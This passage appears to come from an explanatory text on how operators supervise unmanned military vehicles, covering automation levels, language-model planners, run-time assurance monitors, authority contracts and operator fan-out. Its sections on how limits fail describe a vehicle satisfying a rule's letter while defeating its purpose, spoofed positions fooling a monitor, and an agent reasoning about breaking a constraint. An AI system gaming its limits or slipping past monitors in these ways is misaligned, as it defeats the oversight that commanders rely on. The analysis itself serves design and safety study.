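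Human-factors researchers proposed intermediate levels of automation as a compromise that would keep operators involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested such levels with thirty people in a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed. Automating the action stage helped most while the automation worked, but people who no longer performed that stage themselves recovered less well after a failure. When people and software generated options jointly, performance was worse than when either generated them alone. Sharing a task can therefore reduce performance, and the designer has to consider each part of the task separately.

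A reasonable division for the minelayer search might look like this. Only the decisions column has level numbers, because the ten-level scale fits decisions best.

| Task | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding boats | Software scans the sea | Software estimates where unseen boats may be | Software picks search paths (7); the operator can add areas | Software steers |
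| Identifying a boat | Software photographs it | Software shortlists types | Operator chooses a label (3) | Software shares the label |
| Tracking a suspect | Software measures its position | Software predicts its movement | Software schedules return visits (7) | Software steers |
| Assigning vehicles | Software collects fuel levels and positions | Software compares possible plans | Operator approves a plan (5) | Vehicles carry it out |
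| Refuelling | Software reads the gauges | Software forecasts the need | Software chooses the time (7) | Vehicle returns to base |
| Firing | Armed drone shadows the target | Operator checks its identity, with software's help | Operator approves the shot (5) | Armed drone fires |

Most of these choices follow the system that Cummings and colleagues built for the simulated search described earlier. They left identification to the operator partly because automatic target recognition had made little progress by 2012. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the stronger reason today is that a mistake could have serious consequences.

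### How the auction and the operator shared the planning

The study mainly tested whether an operator improves or degrades a team of vehicles that plan for themselves. The vehicles divide tasks through an auction called the consensus-based bundle algorithm, in which each vehicle bids for a set of tasks instead of only its next one. The vehicles then compare bids with their neighbours, and they repeat the bidding and comparing until no task is assigned to more than one vehicle.

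Suppose the robot boat's plan is worth 40 points and would be worth 52 if it also inspected the stopped vessel, so the boat bids 12. The helicopter would have to cut short another search to get there, so it bids 5 and loses. Each vehicle needs only the other's bid, not its position or route. The method always reaches an assignment without conflicts, as long as messages can pass between all the vehicles, directly or through others. Because no single vehicle plans for the whole fleet, planning continues if one is lost. Vehicles can also swap tasks among themselves faster than the control station could reassign the tasks.

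A vehicle with time to spare before its next task could search on the way, but it received no reward for searching water that another vehicle was already going to cover.

The operator could add search areas, approve missile launches, set priorities and time windows, and label each target hostile, unknown or friendly. When the software proposed a schedule, the operator could accept it, alter it or keep the current one.

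To alter a schedule, the operator dragged an unassigned task into a triangle on the screen, and the software tried to fit it in. If fuel, time or a more important task made that impossible, the unassigned task popped back out. The operator could compare the current, proposed and altered schedules using three coloured shapes, where more colour meant more area searched and more tasks done. A new schedule took effect only after the operator approved it, although the researchers described the operator as "on the loop".

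The nine participants who worked with the software as instructed found up to 50 percent more targets than the obedient operator, but their advantage in area searched disappeared when new plans came only every 120 seconds. The researchers' probable explanation is that tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next approved schedule, so long intervals left the vehicles with more spare time, which they spent searching.

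Even at 120 seconds, guided vehicles found more targets in about the same area. People were apparently better at judging where to look and when to go back. Sharing may have helped here, when it had hurt in the 1999 experiment, because the operators added judgement that the planner lacked instead of repeating its calculations.

Human guidance made no measurable difference to tracking or to the number of hostile targets destroyed. Once an operator had labelled a target hostile, the armed drone followed a simple rule of shadowing it until ordered to fire. Cummings and colleagues still count attack as a shared task because they believe a person should remain responsible for a decision with such grave consequences.

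The nine operators were busy for an average of 44 percent of the mission, not counting time spent only watching the screen. This is well below the 70 percent at which earlier research had found that performance can fall. These operators played more video games than average and had no military experience. Participants with military experience had negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles, which is a problem for a military system. Earlier research had also found that operators who refuse to work with such a planner can increase their own workload and make the whole system perform worse.

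The simulation was easier than real operations in two other ways. No vehicle could be destroyed, and the planner allowed for uncertainty about the targets but not about the vehicles' health. A real robot boat with a failing engine might keep winning tasks it could not finish.

### What levels leave out

The table for the minelayer search shows who does each task but little about how the operator and the software help each other. The Defense Science Board made a broader version of this criticism in 2012. After reviewing many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy", it recommended that the department stop using those levels. It argued that Sheridan's scale had given researchers a vocabulary for describing an interaction at one moment, but that the armed services had turned it into a road map, on which progress meant moving a vehicle up to the next level.

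The Board thought this misleading because one vehicle can be at several levels at once. The robot boat may avoid a collision on its own while it waits for approval to approach a suspect. The Board also argued that a road map for the machine draws money and attention away from the displays and tools that show operators what the software is doing. The services then need extra people to compensate.

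Instead, the Board proposed looking at a design from three angles, each of which would add something to the table for the search.

- *The chain of command.* The Board distinguishes a vehicle operator, a team leader who plans the mission, and a commander who assesses the wider situation. The table covers only the tasks of the first two. It does not say who may take the fixed-wing drone away for another mission, or what software should help that person weigh the loss.
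- *The course of the mission.* Most effort had gone into automating the normal, middle part of missions. A designer would also have to divide the work for launch, recovery, bad weather and a sudden change of target.
- *Trade-offs across the whole system.* These include an optimal plan against a resilient one, and a local view against a global one. In the 2012 experiment, looking only four waypoints ahead kept planning fast, but left the vehicles with a local view that the operator had to correct.

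The Board called this framework a candidate and a point of departure. Its report does not test whether designers who use the framework build better systems. The framework is most useful as a set of questions that a list of levels leaves out.

### Coactive design

A more detailed alternative starts from *interdependence*, the way each partner's actions depend on the other's. *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, distinguishes two meanings of autonomy that scales of autonomy levels tend to blur. *Self-sufficiency* is the ability to do a task without help, and *self-directedness* is freedom from outside control. The armed drone may be able to hit a boat without help but have no freedom to choose its target.

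Johnson and colleagues argue that most approaches to dividing work address only how much of these two qualities to give the machine. They include the mixed-initiative approach because it usually focuses on who should have a task or the authority to act. Coactive design focuses on what the partners need from each other while both are working. The researchers compare this to playing music, where a pianist may play the same piece alone or in a duet, but the duet also requires listening and adjusting to the other player.

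They conclude that a machine needs abilities that match its partner's. If the operator needs to know a vehicle's status, the vehicle must be able to report it. If the operator can help with navigation, the navigation software must be able to accept guidance. A designer who wants an operator to help must build the software to accept that help, even with tasks it can usually do alone.

Zach (2016), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, applied the method to a planned Marine Corps reconnaissance team of Marines, drones and ground robots. The main tool is an interdependence analysis table. It breaks each task down into the smallest abilities that the task requires, then examines which team members could supply each ability and how the others could support them. Zach compared Marines working alone, with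 a drone, with a ground robot and with both, as well as each machine alone. The analysis produces requirements of three kinds:

- *observability*: each partner can see what the others are doing and what state they are in
- *predictability*: each can anticipate what the others will do next
- *directability*: each can influence what the others do.

In the minelayer search, the method would change the row for identifying a boat. In the division-of-work table, software shortlists the types and the operator chooses. An interdependence table would also list reading the name on the hull, judging whether the crew is fishing, and checking the boat against a register. It would show that all of these depend on a clear picture, which the robot boat's camera cannot supply at dusk. The designer could then plan another way to identify the boat, such as a heat-sensing camera on the helicopter. The resulting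 requirements might include that the software show the operator the picture it used to make its shortlist, give warning before the helicopter leaves to refuel, and accept an instruction to photograph the boat from the other side.

Zach's thesis is a design analysis, so it shows that the method can produce such requirements but not that a team built to them would perform better. The method is also laborious, and Zach recommended priorities because the project had limited time and money. Interdependence is risky if only the operator can supply an ability, because the vehicles lose it when the link fails. The alternative routes in the table are useful partly because some do not need the operator.

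Researchers still use levels despite these criticisms. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of robots that use large language models, sorts systems into remote control, semi-autonomy and full autonomy. Van Tuijn and colleagues keep their eight levels but allow a different one for each step of a decision. In their naval design, the software gathers and filters data at level 6, but the operator can open the unfiltered view. The software ranks possible actions at level 4, and the operator can create others. Routine manoeuvres then proceed automatically, while safety-critical ones follow the "human-approved" rule.

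The mixed design came from an earlier trial in which two naval experts tried interfaces built entirely at level 4 or level 6, in a scenario that escalated to an acute threat. The experts did not clearly prefer either level for the whole scenario, so van Tuijn and colleagues combined elements of both. Two other experts then assessed the mixed design, and the evaluations supported choosing a level for each step. Four people's opinions of prototypes are thin evidence, but they are consistent with the Defense Science Board's argument that one level does not fit a whole mission. Levels appear to do less harm when designers apply them to single steps rather than to vehicles.

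### Changing the division during the mission

A division of work that suits a quiet search may fail when three suspicious boats appear at once. *Adaptive automation* changes the level of automation during the mission, usually giving the software more to do when the operator's workload rises. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe several possible triggers for this change.

The simplest trigger for shifting work between operator and machine is a time or an event. Software could hand a task back to the operator for part of every hour to keep the operator alert, or take on more work as a bombing run begins. Designers have to choose such triggers in advance, so they may not suit unexpected situations, and they ignore differences between operators. A computer model can instead predict when an operator will struggle, or the system can react when the operator's performance actually drops. Other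 projects use physiological signals. The Cognitive Cockpit, for example, aimed to infer a pilot's mental state from them and adjust the automation to match. When Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan wrote in the mid-2000s, those signals were too noisy and varied too much between people for operational use.

Adaptive support can help without monitoring operators' heart rates. In a more recent experiment, 28 military personnel completed ten missions, alternating between working with and without software that prompted them to switch tasks and allowed a flexible division of work. They performed better relative to their workload with the software, but the benefit varied between roles and teams.

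Who decides on the change also matters. An operator who controls it keeps authority but has to notice and respond to the overload at the busiest moment. Software can react sooner but may leave the operator unsure who is doing what. Van Tuijn and colleagues list this "mode confusion" as a disadvantage of their own mixed design. They suggest setting the modes beforehand and locking critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to autonomous execution during the mission. Pilot-authority contracts also fix in advance what the software may take over. In the minelayer search, the operator could let the software take over vehicle assignments whenever more than five proposals are waiting, while a lock keeps every missile launch subject to the operator's consent. Under the rule that van Tuijn and colleagues propose, the lock would also have to remove the countdown.

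Operators can also change the division by calling a "play", a named plan that sets several vehicles to work at once. The Air Force Research Laboratory led development of IMPACT, a prototype control station from which one operator could call plays for air, ground and surface vehicles defending a simulated base. In the minelayer search, a play called "watch from a distance" might send the fixed-wing drone high above the suspect and place the robot boat behind a headland. The operator gives one order instead of a dozen and knows roughly how the vehicles will carry it out. But somebody has to write each play beforehand, so there may not be one for an unusual situation.

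Who picks the play still matters. An operator who calls a play has already consented to it. At level 5 of the scale by van Tuijn and colleagues, the software selects a play from a preset list and the operator has a limited time to veto it, so the same play would run by exception, that is, unless the operator objects.

Researchers are still collecting basic evidence on when adjusting autonomy and task allocation helps. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* introduces STAR-SKY, a system for testing such adjustments across air, land and sea, and reports data from a pilot study. The paper lists many factors to examine, including fatigue, trust, doctrine and task complexity.

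### Giving the software a role

In all these arrangements, the operator assigns tasks or approves them. The partners could instead have standing roles, so that the software always watches the northern approach, for instance, without waiting for an assignment. A base-defence experiment compared these operator-driven and role-driven structures. Participants managed several simulated unmanned vehicles under both structures, in simpler and more complex missions. Some had a human teammate and others had a software agent, which helps separate the effects of the team's structure from the effects of working with software.

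The choice between structures already matters in practice. AFRL (2024) describes Project BOAR, an Air Force effort to control many kinds of unmanned vehicles on its bases from a central station, for work such as building inspections, emergency response and threat detection. Machines are meant to handle the low-level tasks.

Research on human teams suggests possible benefits and drawbacks of standing roles. Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) compared functional teams, which divide work by type of task, with divisional teams, in which each member handles every type. Functional teams performed better overall. Divisional teams coped better with uncertainty about when tasks would arrive, but they duplicated assignments, left vehicles underused and communicated too little. In a second experiment, tools for sharing information reduced duplication and workload and improved performance. These results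 may not carry over to software teammates, since the teams were made up of people, but they suggest that software with a standing role needs to show the operator which tasks it has already taken on. Otherwise, the operator may send a second vehicle to the same boat.

### Planners based on language models

Experts in the Navy's Intelligent Autonomy programme struggled to state a mission in the form the software required. Large language models remove part of that obstacle, because the operator can type an ordinary sentence. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns one such instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones, though so far only in simulation. The operator then checks a plan instead of building one. *GURU* (2026) proposes a similar division for teams of aircraft, in which the person sets the intent and constraints, handles exceptions and authorises actions, while the aircraft estimate,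 coordinate and move on their own.

Early results for planning are promising. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) reports a 94 percent mission success rate for its planner. People planning the same kind of mission got tired and left gaps in their search paths. The planner matched people on well-defined tasks in stable conditions but still needed their help when conditions changed. An operator who received a weather alert might tell it to avoid the northwest quadrant. When operators flagged a problem and gave a short correction, the system replanned successfully in 97 percent of cases. Software did the detailed planning and people redirected it, much as in the division that worked in the 2012 experiment, but operators can now give a correction in a sentence.

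Language-model planners can also run under consent without much delay. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) tested one on robots that take apart electric-car batteries. Participants stated what they wanted, a second language model and a conventional program checked the resulting list of steps, and the robots did not move until the participant approved it. All 14 requests went through this process. It took an average of 198 seconds to get from request to action, compared with roughly 300 for manual planning, and participants reported a low workload. The pilot was small and had no control group, and a battery, unlike a vessel, stays still while the operator reads the plan. A three-minute wait would be acceptable for planning the minelayer search, but not for responding to a boat that suddenly turns towards the ship.

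Consent is useful only if the operator notices when a plan is wrong. The 97 percent figure counts the plans that operators flagged, so it does not show how many faulty plans they approved. Errors may be harder to spot in a fluent plan, and operators are less likely to know the weak points of a plan they did not build. *UAV-SwarmAgent* lists a user study measuring error detection, planning time and workload as future work.

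## Setting the limits on what the vehicle may do

Every division of work in the search for the minelayer leaves the vehicles to make some decisions alone, such as which path to search or when to refuel. The designer has to set the limits on those decisions. Schraagen argues that a limit exists whether or not anyone chose it, because no machine can cope with every situation it may meet in the real world.

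### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen's account of *bounded autonomy* builds on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of *bounded rationality*. Simon held that the human mind is far too limited for the problems it faces, so people build a simplified model of their situation and behave rationally within that model. Schraagen argues that a machine likewise behaves autonomously only with regard to a simplified model. The robot boat's model, for example, might contain hulls, wakes and currents. If it doesn't contain drifting nets, the boat has no sensible way to deal with one.

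Simon measured people against the perfectly informed chooser of economic theory. For machines, Schraagen takes the ideal from a framework that Kaber, a human-factors researcher, published in 2018. Kaber set three conditions for autonomy:

- *Viability*: the machine can keep its basic functions going in its surroundings. The robot boat stays afloat and powered in the strait's weather.
- *Independence*: it does its work without help from anyone else.
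- *Self-governance*: it is free to define its own goals and form a strategy for reaching them.

Kaber counts a machine as autonomous in a given context only if it scores high on all three criteria, and therefore rejected the term "semi-autonomous". By this standard, nothing yet built is autonomous outside known and unchanging surroundings. Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns from the 1970s that defend ships against incoming missiles, come close. They withstand conditions at sea and, once a crew has switched them on, they find, track and shoot at targets unaided. But they cannot set their own goals, so they are automated rather than autonomous.

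Schraagen relaxes each condition. The machine has to be viable only for a few functions and a limited time. It depends on parameters and constraints that people fixed earlier, so it is not fully independent. It pursues goals that people supply rather than governing itself, using what it learned in training and a model of its surroundings that it keeps updating. The conditions are relaxed partly for practical reasons. No weapon meets Kaber's conditions, and one that did would be useless to a responsible commander, who could not predict whether it would obey the rules of engagement.

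The relaxed version has two layers. *Mission autonomy* covers what the system should do and within which constraints. People decide this, often hundreds of them, as they plan, design, test and authorise the system. *Platform autonomy* is what the vehicle does by itself inside those constraints. In the search, the navy's staff decide that the armed drone may shadow hostile boats north of a certain line, and the drone works out how to follow one. "Mission autonomy" is an awkward name for human decisions, and the aerospace industry uses the term for almost the opposite, the onboard software that chooses tactics.

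### What the label hides

If every existing system is bounded, calling a system bounded doesn't distinguish it from any other, and Schraagen accepts this for weapons. A guided missile usually attacks a single target that a person has chosen, while the Harpy, a *loitering munition*, flies a search pattern over an area and dives into any radar that fits its criteria. People programmed the parameters of both, so Schraagen sees a difference of degree and thinks the debate over which weapons count as autonomous has been largely irrelevant.

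The missile's operator knows what it is meant to hit, but the Harpy's operator knows only a description of the target. The Harpy could therefore attack a civilian radar that happened to fit the description, while the missile would attack one only if somebody had picked it. The ship's gun differs from both because its crew watches it work and can physically disable it. Schraagen reports these facts and names the Harpy as one of very few weapons in use with the person out of the loop, but the label "boundedly autonomous" applies equally to all three.

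Eggert, a contributor to the same book, objects that human control before a weapon is activated does not show that no control is needed afterwards. Schraagen agrees, but replies that testing should have revealed any mismatch between what people intended and what the weapon does. This reply is hard to reconcile with the argument for bounded autonomy. If machines fall short because their models leave out much of the world, the people who write the limits and choose the tests are also working from simplified models. Elsewhere in the chapter, Schraagen himself warns that test conditions may not represent the conditions of use and that surprise is "continuous and ever-present". Limits set beforehand are therefore necessary, but they cannot be the only form of human control. The dispute over meaningful human control is about how much more people need.

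The concept still helps a designer focus on who constrained a vehicle and how, rather than on how autonomous it is. For that purpose, it needs more detail about how wide the limits are, how long the vehicle will operate under them, and who can change them after launch.

### Five kinds of limit

Limits on an unmanned vehicle concern place, time, task, resources or authority. The table gives an example of each from the search and the information the vehicle needs to follow it.

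| Kind | Example | What the vehicle must know | What it does at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The fixed-wing drone stays out of a neighbouring state's airspace | Its position, speed and turning circle | Turns back |
| Time | The robot boat may shadow a suspect until 18:00 | The time | Breaks off and resumes its patrol |
| Task | The helicopter may photograph fishing boats but not hover over them | What lies below it | Moves away and photographs from the side |
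| Resource | Each vehicle keeps enough fuel to get home, plus a fifth | Fuel, distance and wind | Heads for base |
| Authority | The armed drone fires only with the operator's approval | Whether a valid approval for this target has arrived | Waits |

The vehicle can check some of these limits with a clock or a fuel gauge. The rule about hovering is harder to apply because the helicopter must first recognise a fishing boat. Designers can sometimes replace such a judgement with a measurement. For instance, the crews of close-in guns set minimum and maximum values for a target's speed and angle of approach. The gun can check these values reliably, but they describe a missile only roughly.

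Limits also affect one another. A detour around forbidden airspace burns fuel, so a limit on where a drone may fly can make it reach its fuel limit sooner. Every limit needs the entry in the last column, because "Do not cross this line" is incomplete until someone has decided what the drone should do when it reaches the line, including when it has lost contact.

### Contracts between pilot and computer

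A limit on authority can be expressed as a contract that the operator agrees to before the mission. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson for a 2002 NATO symposium, describes such a system, called PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks), which Britain's Cognitive Cockpit project devised for fighter pilots. The pilot assigns each task to one of six levels, and the computer must keep to that assignment.

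| Level | Name | The computer | The pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Does nothing | Has full control |
| 1 | At call | Advises if asked | Has full control |
| 2 | Advisory | Advises | Accepts the advice or not |
| 3 | In support | Advises, and acts if authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4 | Direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Can revoke it |
| 5 | Automatic | Acts | Can interrupt |

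The four middle levels are named after army terms for how much support one unit must give another, so military users already know roughly what the names mean. Level 3 is management by consent and level 4 is management by exception. PACT has fewer levels than Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale and, more importantly, it adds rules for moving between levels.

Taylor and colleagues illustrate those rules with chaff, the metal strips that an aircraft releases to confuse enemy radar. The pilot has set chaff release at level 5, so the computer releases it without prompting the pilot. The contract allows that level to drop to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1, in certain circumstances, for example when less than 30 percent of the chaff is left. The display shows the current level and which other levels are permitted or forbidden, and the pilot can look up what triggers each change. The software can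 adjust its own authority during a fight, when the pilot has no time, but only in ways the pilot approved on the ground.

In the search, the operator could use such a contract to let the robot boat inspect stopped vessels at level 4 and have it drop to level 3 when its camera can no longer read a hull number. The lock on missile launches would become a contract at level 3 that permits no higher level.

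The project demonstrated PACT in a prototype cockpit and planned to use it against disorientation, in which pilots lose their sense of which way is up. Disorientation accounted for a fifth of the US Air Force's most serious accidents between 1991 and 2000, and for 60 deaths. It is most dangerous when the pilot does not notice it. For that case, Taylor and colleagues proposed raising the ground-collision system only to level 3, at which it acts if the pilot authorises it. But a pilot who believes the aircraft is level has no reason to authorise a recovery. They relied on increasingly insistent warnings to bring the pilot back into control, and kept level 4 for pilots who were struggling or incapacitated. Their reasons for caution included the risk that pilots' skills would fade, and they noted that overriding a pilot's authority had "proved hard to sell".

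### Permissions and obligations

A contract sets how much authority the computer has over a task, but it covers little of how rules for several vehicles combine. Designers can use *deontic logic*, the logic of duties and permissions, to work that out. Its basic statement is O(*a*), "action *a* is obligatory". Forbidding an action means obliging the vehicle not to do it, so F(*a*) = O(not *a*). In the standard version, an action is permitted if it is not forbidden, so P(*a*) = not F(*a*).

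Soar Technology, an American software company, used such rules in its Intelligent Control Framework, a system for one soldier directing several air and ground robots. The framework gives the robots as much freedom as possible by default, and lets the user or a supervising program restrict particular behaviours without restricting the whole vehicle. *A Framework for Supporting Teamwork between Humans and Autonomous Systems* (DeKoven and Murphy, 2006) describes how the system sets levels of autonomy. In each cycle, the software takes in the user's actions and the vehicles' reports, and assesses how the situation affects each vehicle's abilities. Smoke, for example, threatens a ground robot's sensors but not its wheels. The software then fills in a table with one autonomy level for every combination of task and ability. In the paper's sample table, a drone that is reporting has high autonomy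 over its camera and low autonomy over where it flies, while a ground robot that is attacking has low autonomy over its weapons.

The table draws on several kinds of rules. Some come from doctrine, such as the rule that firing requires human approval. Others reflect which steps of a task must come first, which of a vehicle's systems are broken, or what people do badly, such as working when they have too much to remember. The software rewrites the table in every cycle, so a "low" in one of its cells restrains a vehicle only until the software changes its assessment. The doctrinal rule restrains the software itself, as long as the software cannot rewrite it. A designer should therefore put any rule that must hold throughout the mission outside the table, somewhere the software cannot change it.

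DeKoven and Murphy concluded from building the framework that it was dangerous for the software to interpret a situation and act on it without confirming with the user. They also wanted users who override a decision to be able to say whether they are correcting that one action or the rule behind it. For example, an operator who stops the robot boat from approaching a trawler could specify whether it should stay away from only that trawler or from all trawlers. These lessons come from the developers' own experience, since they had not yet run a rigorous user study.

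Writing rules formally makes some conflicts between them easy to find. Suppose a drone must return when its fuel falls to the reserve, O(return), and must never enter the neighbouring state's airspace, F(enter). If a headwind leaves it only enough fuel for the direct route home, which crosses that airspace, no action satisfies both rules. A program can detect this conflict before launch by checking the rules against possible routes, but it cannot decide which rule should take priority. *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning* (2024), which uses the same Soar software architecture, finds that an agent in such a dilemma has to reason about its own goals, and that the knowledge it needs depends on the ethical approach built into its planning. An agent that treats the airspace rule as absolute would ditch in the sea, while one that weighs consequences might cross the airspace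 for two minutes. The navy would do better to rank the rules itself before launch.

### Run-time assurance

Even if a plan obeys a rule against entering an area, wind or a software fault can make the aircraft drift across the boundary. *Run-time assurance* guards against this with a simple, verified monitor that takes over when the complex software is about to break a limit. Engineers have built versions of it since the 1990s. It works in the following steps.

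1. The designers write the limit as something measurable, such as "distance to the boundary stays above zero".
2. They choose a backup manoeuvre simple enough to analyse completely, such as a steady turn away from the boundary.
3. In flight, the complex software proposes a command.
4. The monitor estimates where the aircraft is and how it is moving, preferably from sensors that the complex software does not use.
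5. It predicts where the proposed command would leave the aircraft at the next check, and whether the backup manoeuvre would still work from there.
6. If it would, the command goes through. If not, the monitor discards the command and starts the backup.
7. Once the aircraft has a comfortable margin again, the monitor returns control and tells the operator what happened. The margin for returning control is larger than the one for taking it, or the two would switch back and forth.

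Let *S* be the set of states in which the aircraft is within the limit, and let *R* be the smaller set from which the backup manoeuvre keeps it in *S* indefinitely. The monitor accepts a command only if the aircraft will stay in *S* until the next check and be in *R* at that check. This guarantees that an aircraft that starts in *R* never leaves *S*, because at every check it either has a safe command or can begin the backup manoeuvre from a state where that manoeuvre works.

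The limit would hold however the complex software works, even if it were a neural network that nobody could verify. Engineers do have to verify the monitor, the backup, the switch between them, the sensors and the model of how the aircraft moves. The guarantee covers only the limits they wrote down, so a monitor that keeps a drone inside its area will not stop it from searching the wrong part of that area.

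The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision system, in service since 2014, is the best-known working example of protecting an unaware pilot, and it takes a different approach from PACT. It compares a predicted escape path with a stored map of the terrain. At the last moment when the escape would still work, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up without waiting for the pilot's approval. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 whose student pilot had blacked out in a hard turn. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. That record is strong evidence that automatic enforcement works for the ground, which stays still and which engineers can map in advance, but other aircraft and fishing boats are harder to predict.

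### The margin inside a boundary

The fifth step requires knowing how close to a boundary the aircraft may fly before the backup has to start. Suppose the fixed-wing drone is flying straight at the edge of its permitted area at 30 metres per second. The monitor takes time to detect the problem and the controls take time to respond, two seconds in total, so the drone covers 30 × 2 = 60 metres before it begins to turn.

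It then banks at 30 degrees. In a level turn, the vertical part of the lift *L* holds up the weight, so *L* cos *φ* = *mg*, where *φ* is the bank angle. The horizontal part bends the path into a circle of radius *r*, so *L* sin *φ* = *mv*²/*r*. Dividing the second equation by the first and rearranging gives

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*) = 900 / (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 159 metres.

After a quarter circle, the drone is flying parallel to the boundary and has moved one radius closer to it. The margin is therefore 60 + 159 = 219 metres, before any allowance for wind, position error or the time the drone takes to roll into the bank.

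Speed matters most, because the turn radius grows with its square. At 60 metres per second, the margin would be about 756 metres. Wind towards the boundary also increases the margin. At the original speed, with a 10-metre-per-second wind, the drone covers 80 metres during the delay. The wind still pushes it outwards after a quarter turn, so it must turn about 109 degrees before it stops getting closer. This raises the margin to about 331 metres, about 50% more than in still air.

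In a square one kilometre on each side, a fixed margin of 219 metres along every edge leaves only 32 percent of the area for searching, and a margin of 331 metres leaves 11 percent. A monitor that also takes the drone's heading into account can recover much of this area. If the drone approaches the edge at 30 degrees instead of head-on, it gets 30 metres closer to it during the delay and another 21 in the turn, so a margin of 51 metres is enough in still air. But engineers then have to verify a more complicated monitor.

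### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Such limits now apply to much faster machines. General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A for the first time in August 2025, and Anduril flew its YFQ-44A that October. Both are jets that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. In February 2026 the Air Force reported that the YFQ-42A had taken on mission software from Collins Aerospace, and the YFQ-44A had taken on software from Shield AI. A common standard separates the mission software from the aircraft's flight controls, so the Air Force can replace one without redesigning the other.

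The interface between the mission software and the flight controls is a natural place for a monitor. The flight controls could reject any command that would take the aircraft out of its permitted area, whichever company's software sent it, and the mission software could be changed without altering the verified part.

Weapons tests have also kept a limit on the aircraft's authority. In December 2025 Boeing's MQ-28 destroyed a target drone over Australia with an air-to-air missile. A crewed fighter supplied tracking data, and the uncrewed aircraft fired after the crew of a radar aircraft had authorised the shot. Announcements of these flights focused on what the aircraft achieved. Counting how often an aircraft came close to a limit, and how often something had to intervene, would be a better measure of the limits.

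### How limits fail

A vehicle cannot detect that a limit is missing from its list. The close-in guns will destroy a friendly aircraft that matches their criteria for speed and angle of approach, because those criteria don't include whose aircraft it is. No alarm sounds and the log shows a system working as designed, so the people in charge learn of the gap from the damage. By default, the framework lets robots do anything nobody has forbidden, which makes such gaps more dangerous. Allowing only listed actions is safer for weapons, but it stops the vehicle whenever something new comes up.

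Limits that are too tight have more visible effects. The vehicle repeatedly stops, asks for help or hands control to its monitor. Schraagen describes self-driving cars that are hit from behind because they brake hard for pigeons, which a human driver would expect to fly off. In the search, a drone confined to 11 percent of its square would spend most of its time turning. People respond to such limits by removing them. DeKoven and Murphy cite numerous studies in which users ignored, switched off or removed automation, often because of flaws that a better interface would have corrected. The designers of the F-16 system anticipated this. They ranked preventing collisions below not endangering the aircraft and not interfering with ordinary flying, so the system waits until the last moment to act.

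A sound limit also fails if the vehicle's estimate of its position relative to that limit is wrong. Suppose false satellite signals make the drone appear 300 metres further inside the boundary than it really is. The monitor starts the turn when the margin appears to be 219 metres. By then the drone is already 81 metres across, and it will be 300 metres across before it flies parallel to the line. Throughout, it reports that it is inside. A disagreement between sources, such as the drone's reported position and the ship's radar, can reveal the error. If the monitor and the planner use the same receiver, they will have the same position error, and a margin that does not grow with uncertainty about position protects only against wind and slow reactions. Tests can estimate how often such errors occur, but only for the conditions they include.

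The last failure occurs when a vehicle obeys the letter of a limit but defeats its purpose. The navy tells the robot boat to stay at least 500 metres from the suspect so as not to alarm its crew, and the boat circles at 501 metres all night, which can still alarm them. As with the missing rule, the log records no violation, but here somebody did foresee the danger and chose the wrong number. A track that stays close to the edge of a limit is one sign of this failure. Limits on authority can fail in the same way. The armed drone may not fire until the operator approves, but an operator who approves two seconds after the picture arrives has satisfied the rule without having had time to study the picture. That becomes more likely as the same operator has to watch more vehicles.

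## Working out how many vehicles one person can supervise

An operator who approves a strike two seconds after the picture arrives may be careless or may have eight other vehicles waiting for an answer. The number of vehicles one operator can supervise effectively, called *fan-out*, depends mainly on how long each vehicle can be left alone and how long the operator needs to put it right. Researchers estimate fan-out from those two times, and first did so for ground robots.

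### The basic formula

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the two definitions on which the formula rests:

- *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a vehicle can be expected to run unattended before its performance drops below a chosen threshold.
- *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring the vehicle back above the threshold. It includes finding out what is wrong, deciding what to do and telling the vehicle.

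A fan-out figure means little without the threshold for acceptable performance used to calculate it. If the navy lets a robot boat stray 500 metres from its search line, the boat can go unattended far longer than if the limit is 50 metres, and the same operator can apparently supervise more boats.

Suppose the vehicles are identical and work independently. Each one runs alone for NT, then needs the operator for IT, so its full cycle lasts NT + IT. With *N* vehicles, the operator has to fit *N* interactions into that cycle, so *N* × IT cannot exceed NT + IT. The largest *N* that fits is

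FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

The "plus one" in the fan-out formula is the vehicle the operator is attending to while the others run alone. If a vehicle can run alone for 240 seconds and each intervention takes 30 seconds, fan-out is 240/30 + 1 = 9. The operator gives each of the nine vehicles a 30-second turn in a 270-second cycle. This works only if the vehicles need help in strict rotation and the operator never pauses.

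### Adding the waiting

Real vehicles have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell separate the time a vehicle spends in a queue, while the operator deals with another one, from the time it spends in trouble without the operator noticing. They add both to the denominator as waiting time (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

With 30 seconds of waiting, the nine vehicles become 240/(30 + 30) + 1 = 5.

The revised formula accounts for poor performance as well as the operator's time. Cummings and Mitchell count waiting as if it prolonged the interaction, because a vehicle stays below the performance threshold until the operator has dealt with it. A queued vehicle takes up none of the operator's time, so a pure time budget would add waiting to the cycle instead, lengthening it to 300 seconds and making room for a tenth vehicle. But that fleet would spend part of every cycle performing below standard.

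This formula has its own weakness, because waiting time depends on the number of vehicles, which the formula is supposed to find. The table shows how much this matters, using a simple queueing model that keeps the averages of 240 and 30 seconds but lets both times vary at random (with exponential distributions). The model assumes that the operator notices every problem immediately and handles one vehicle at a time.

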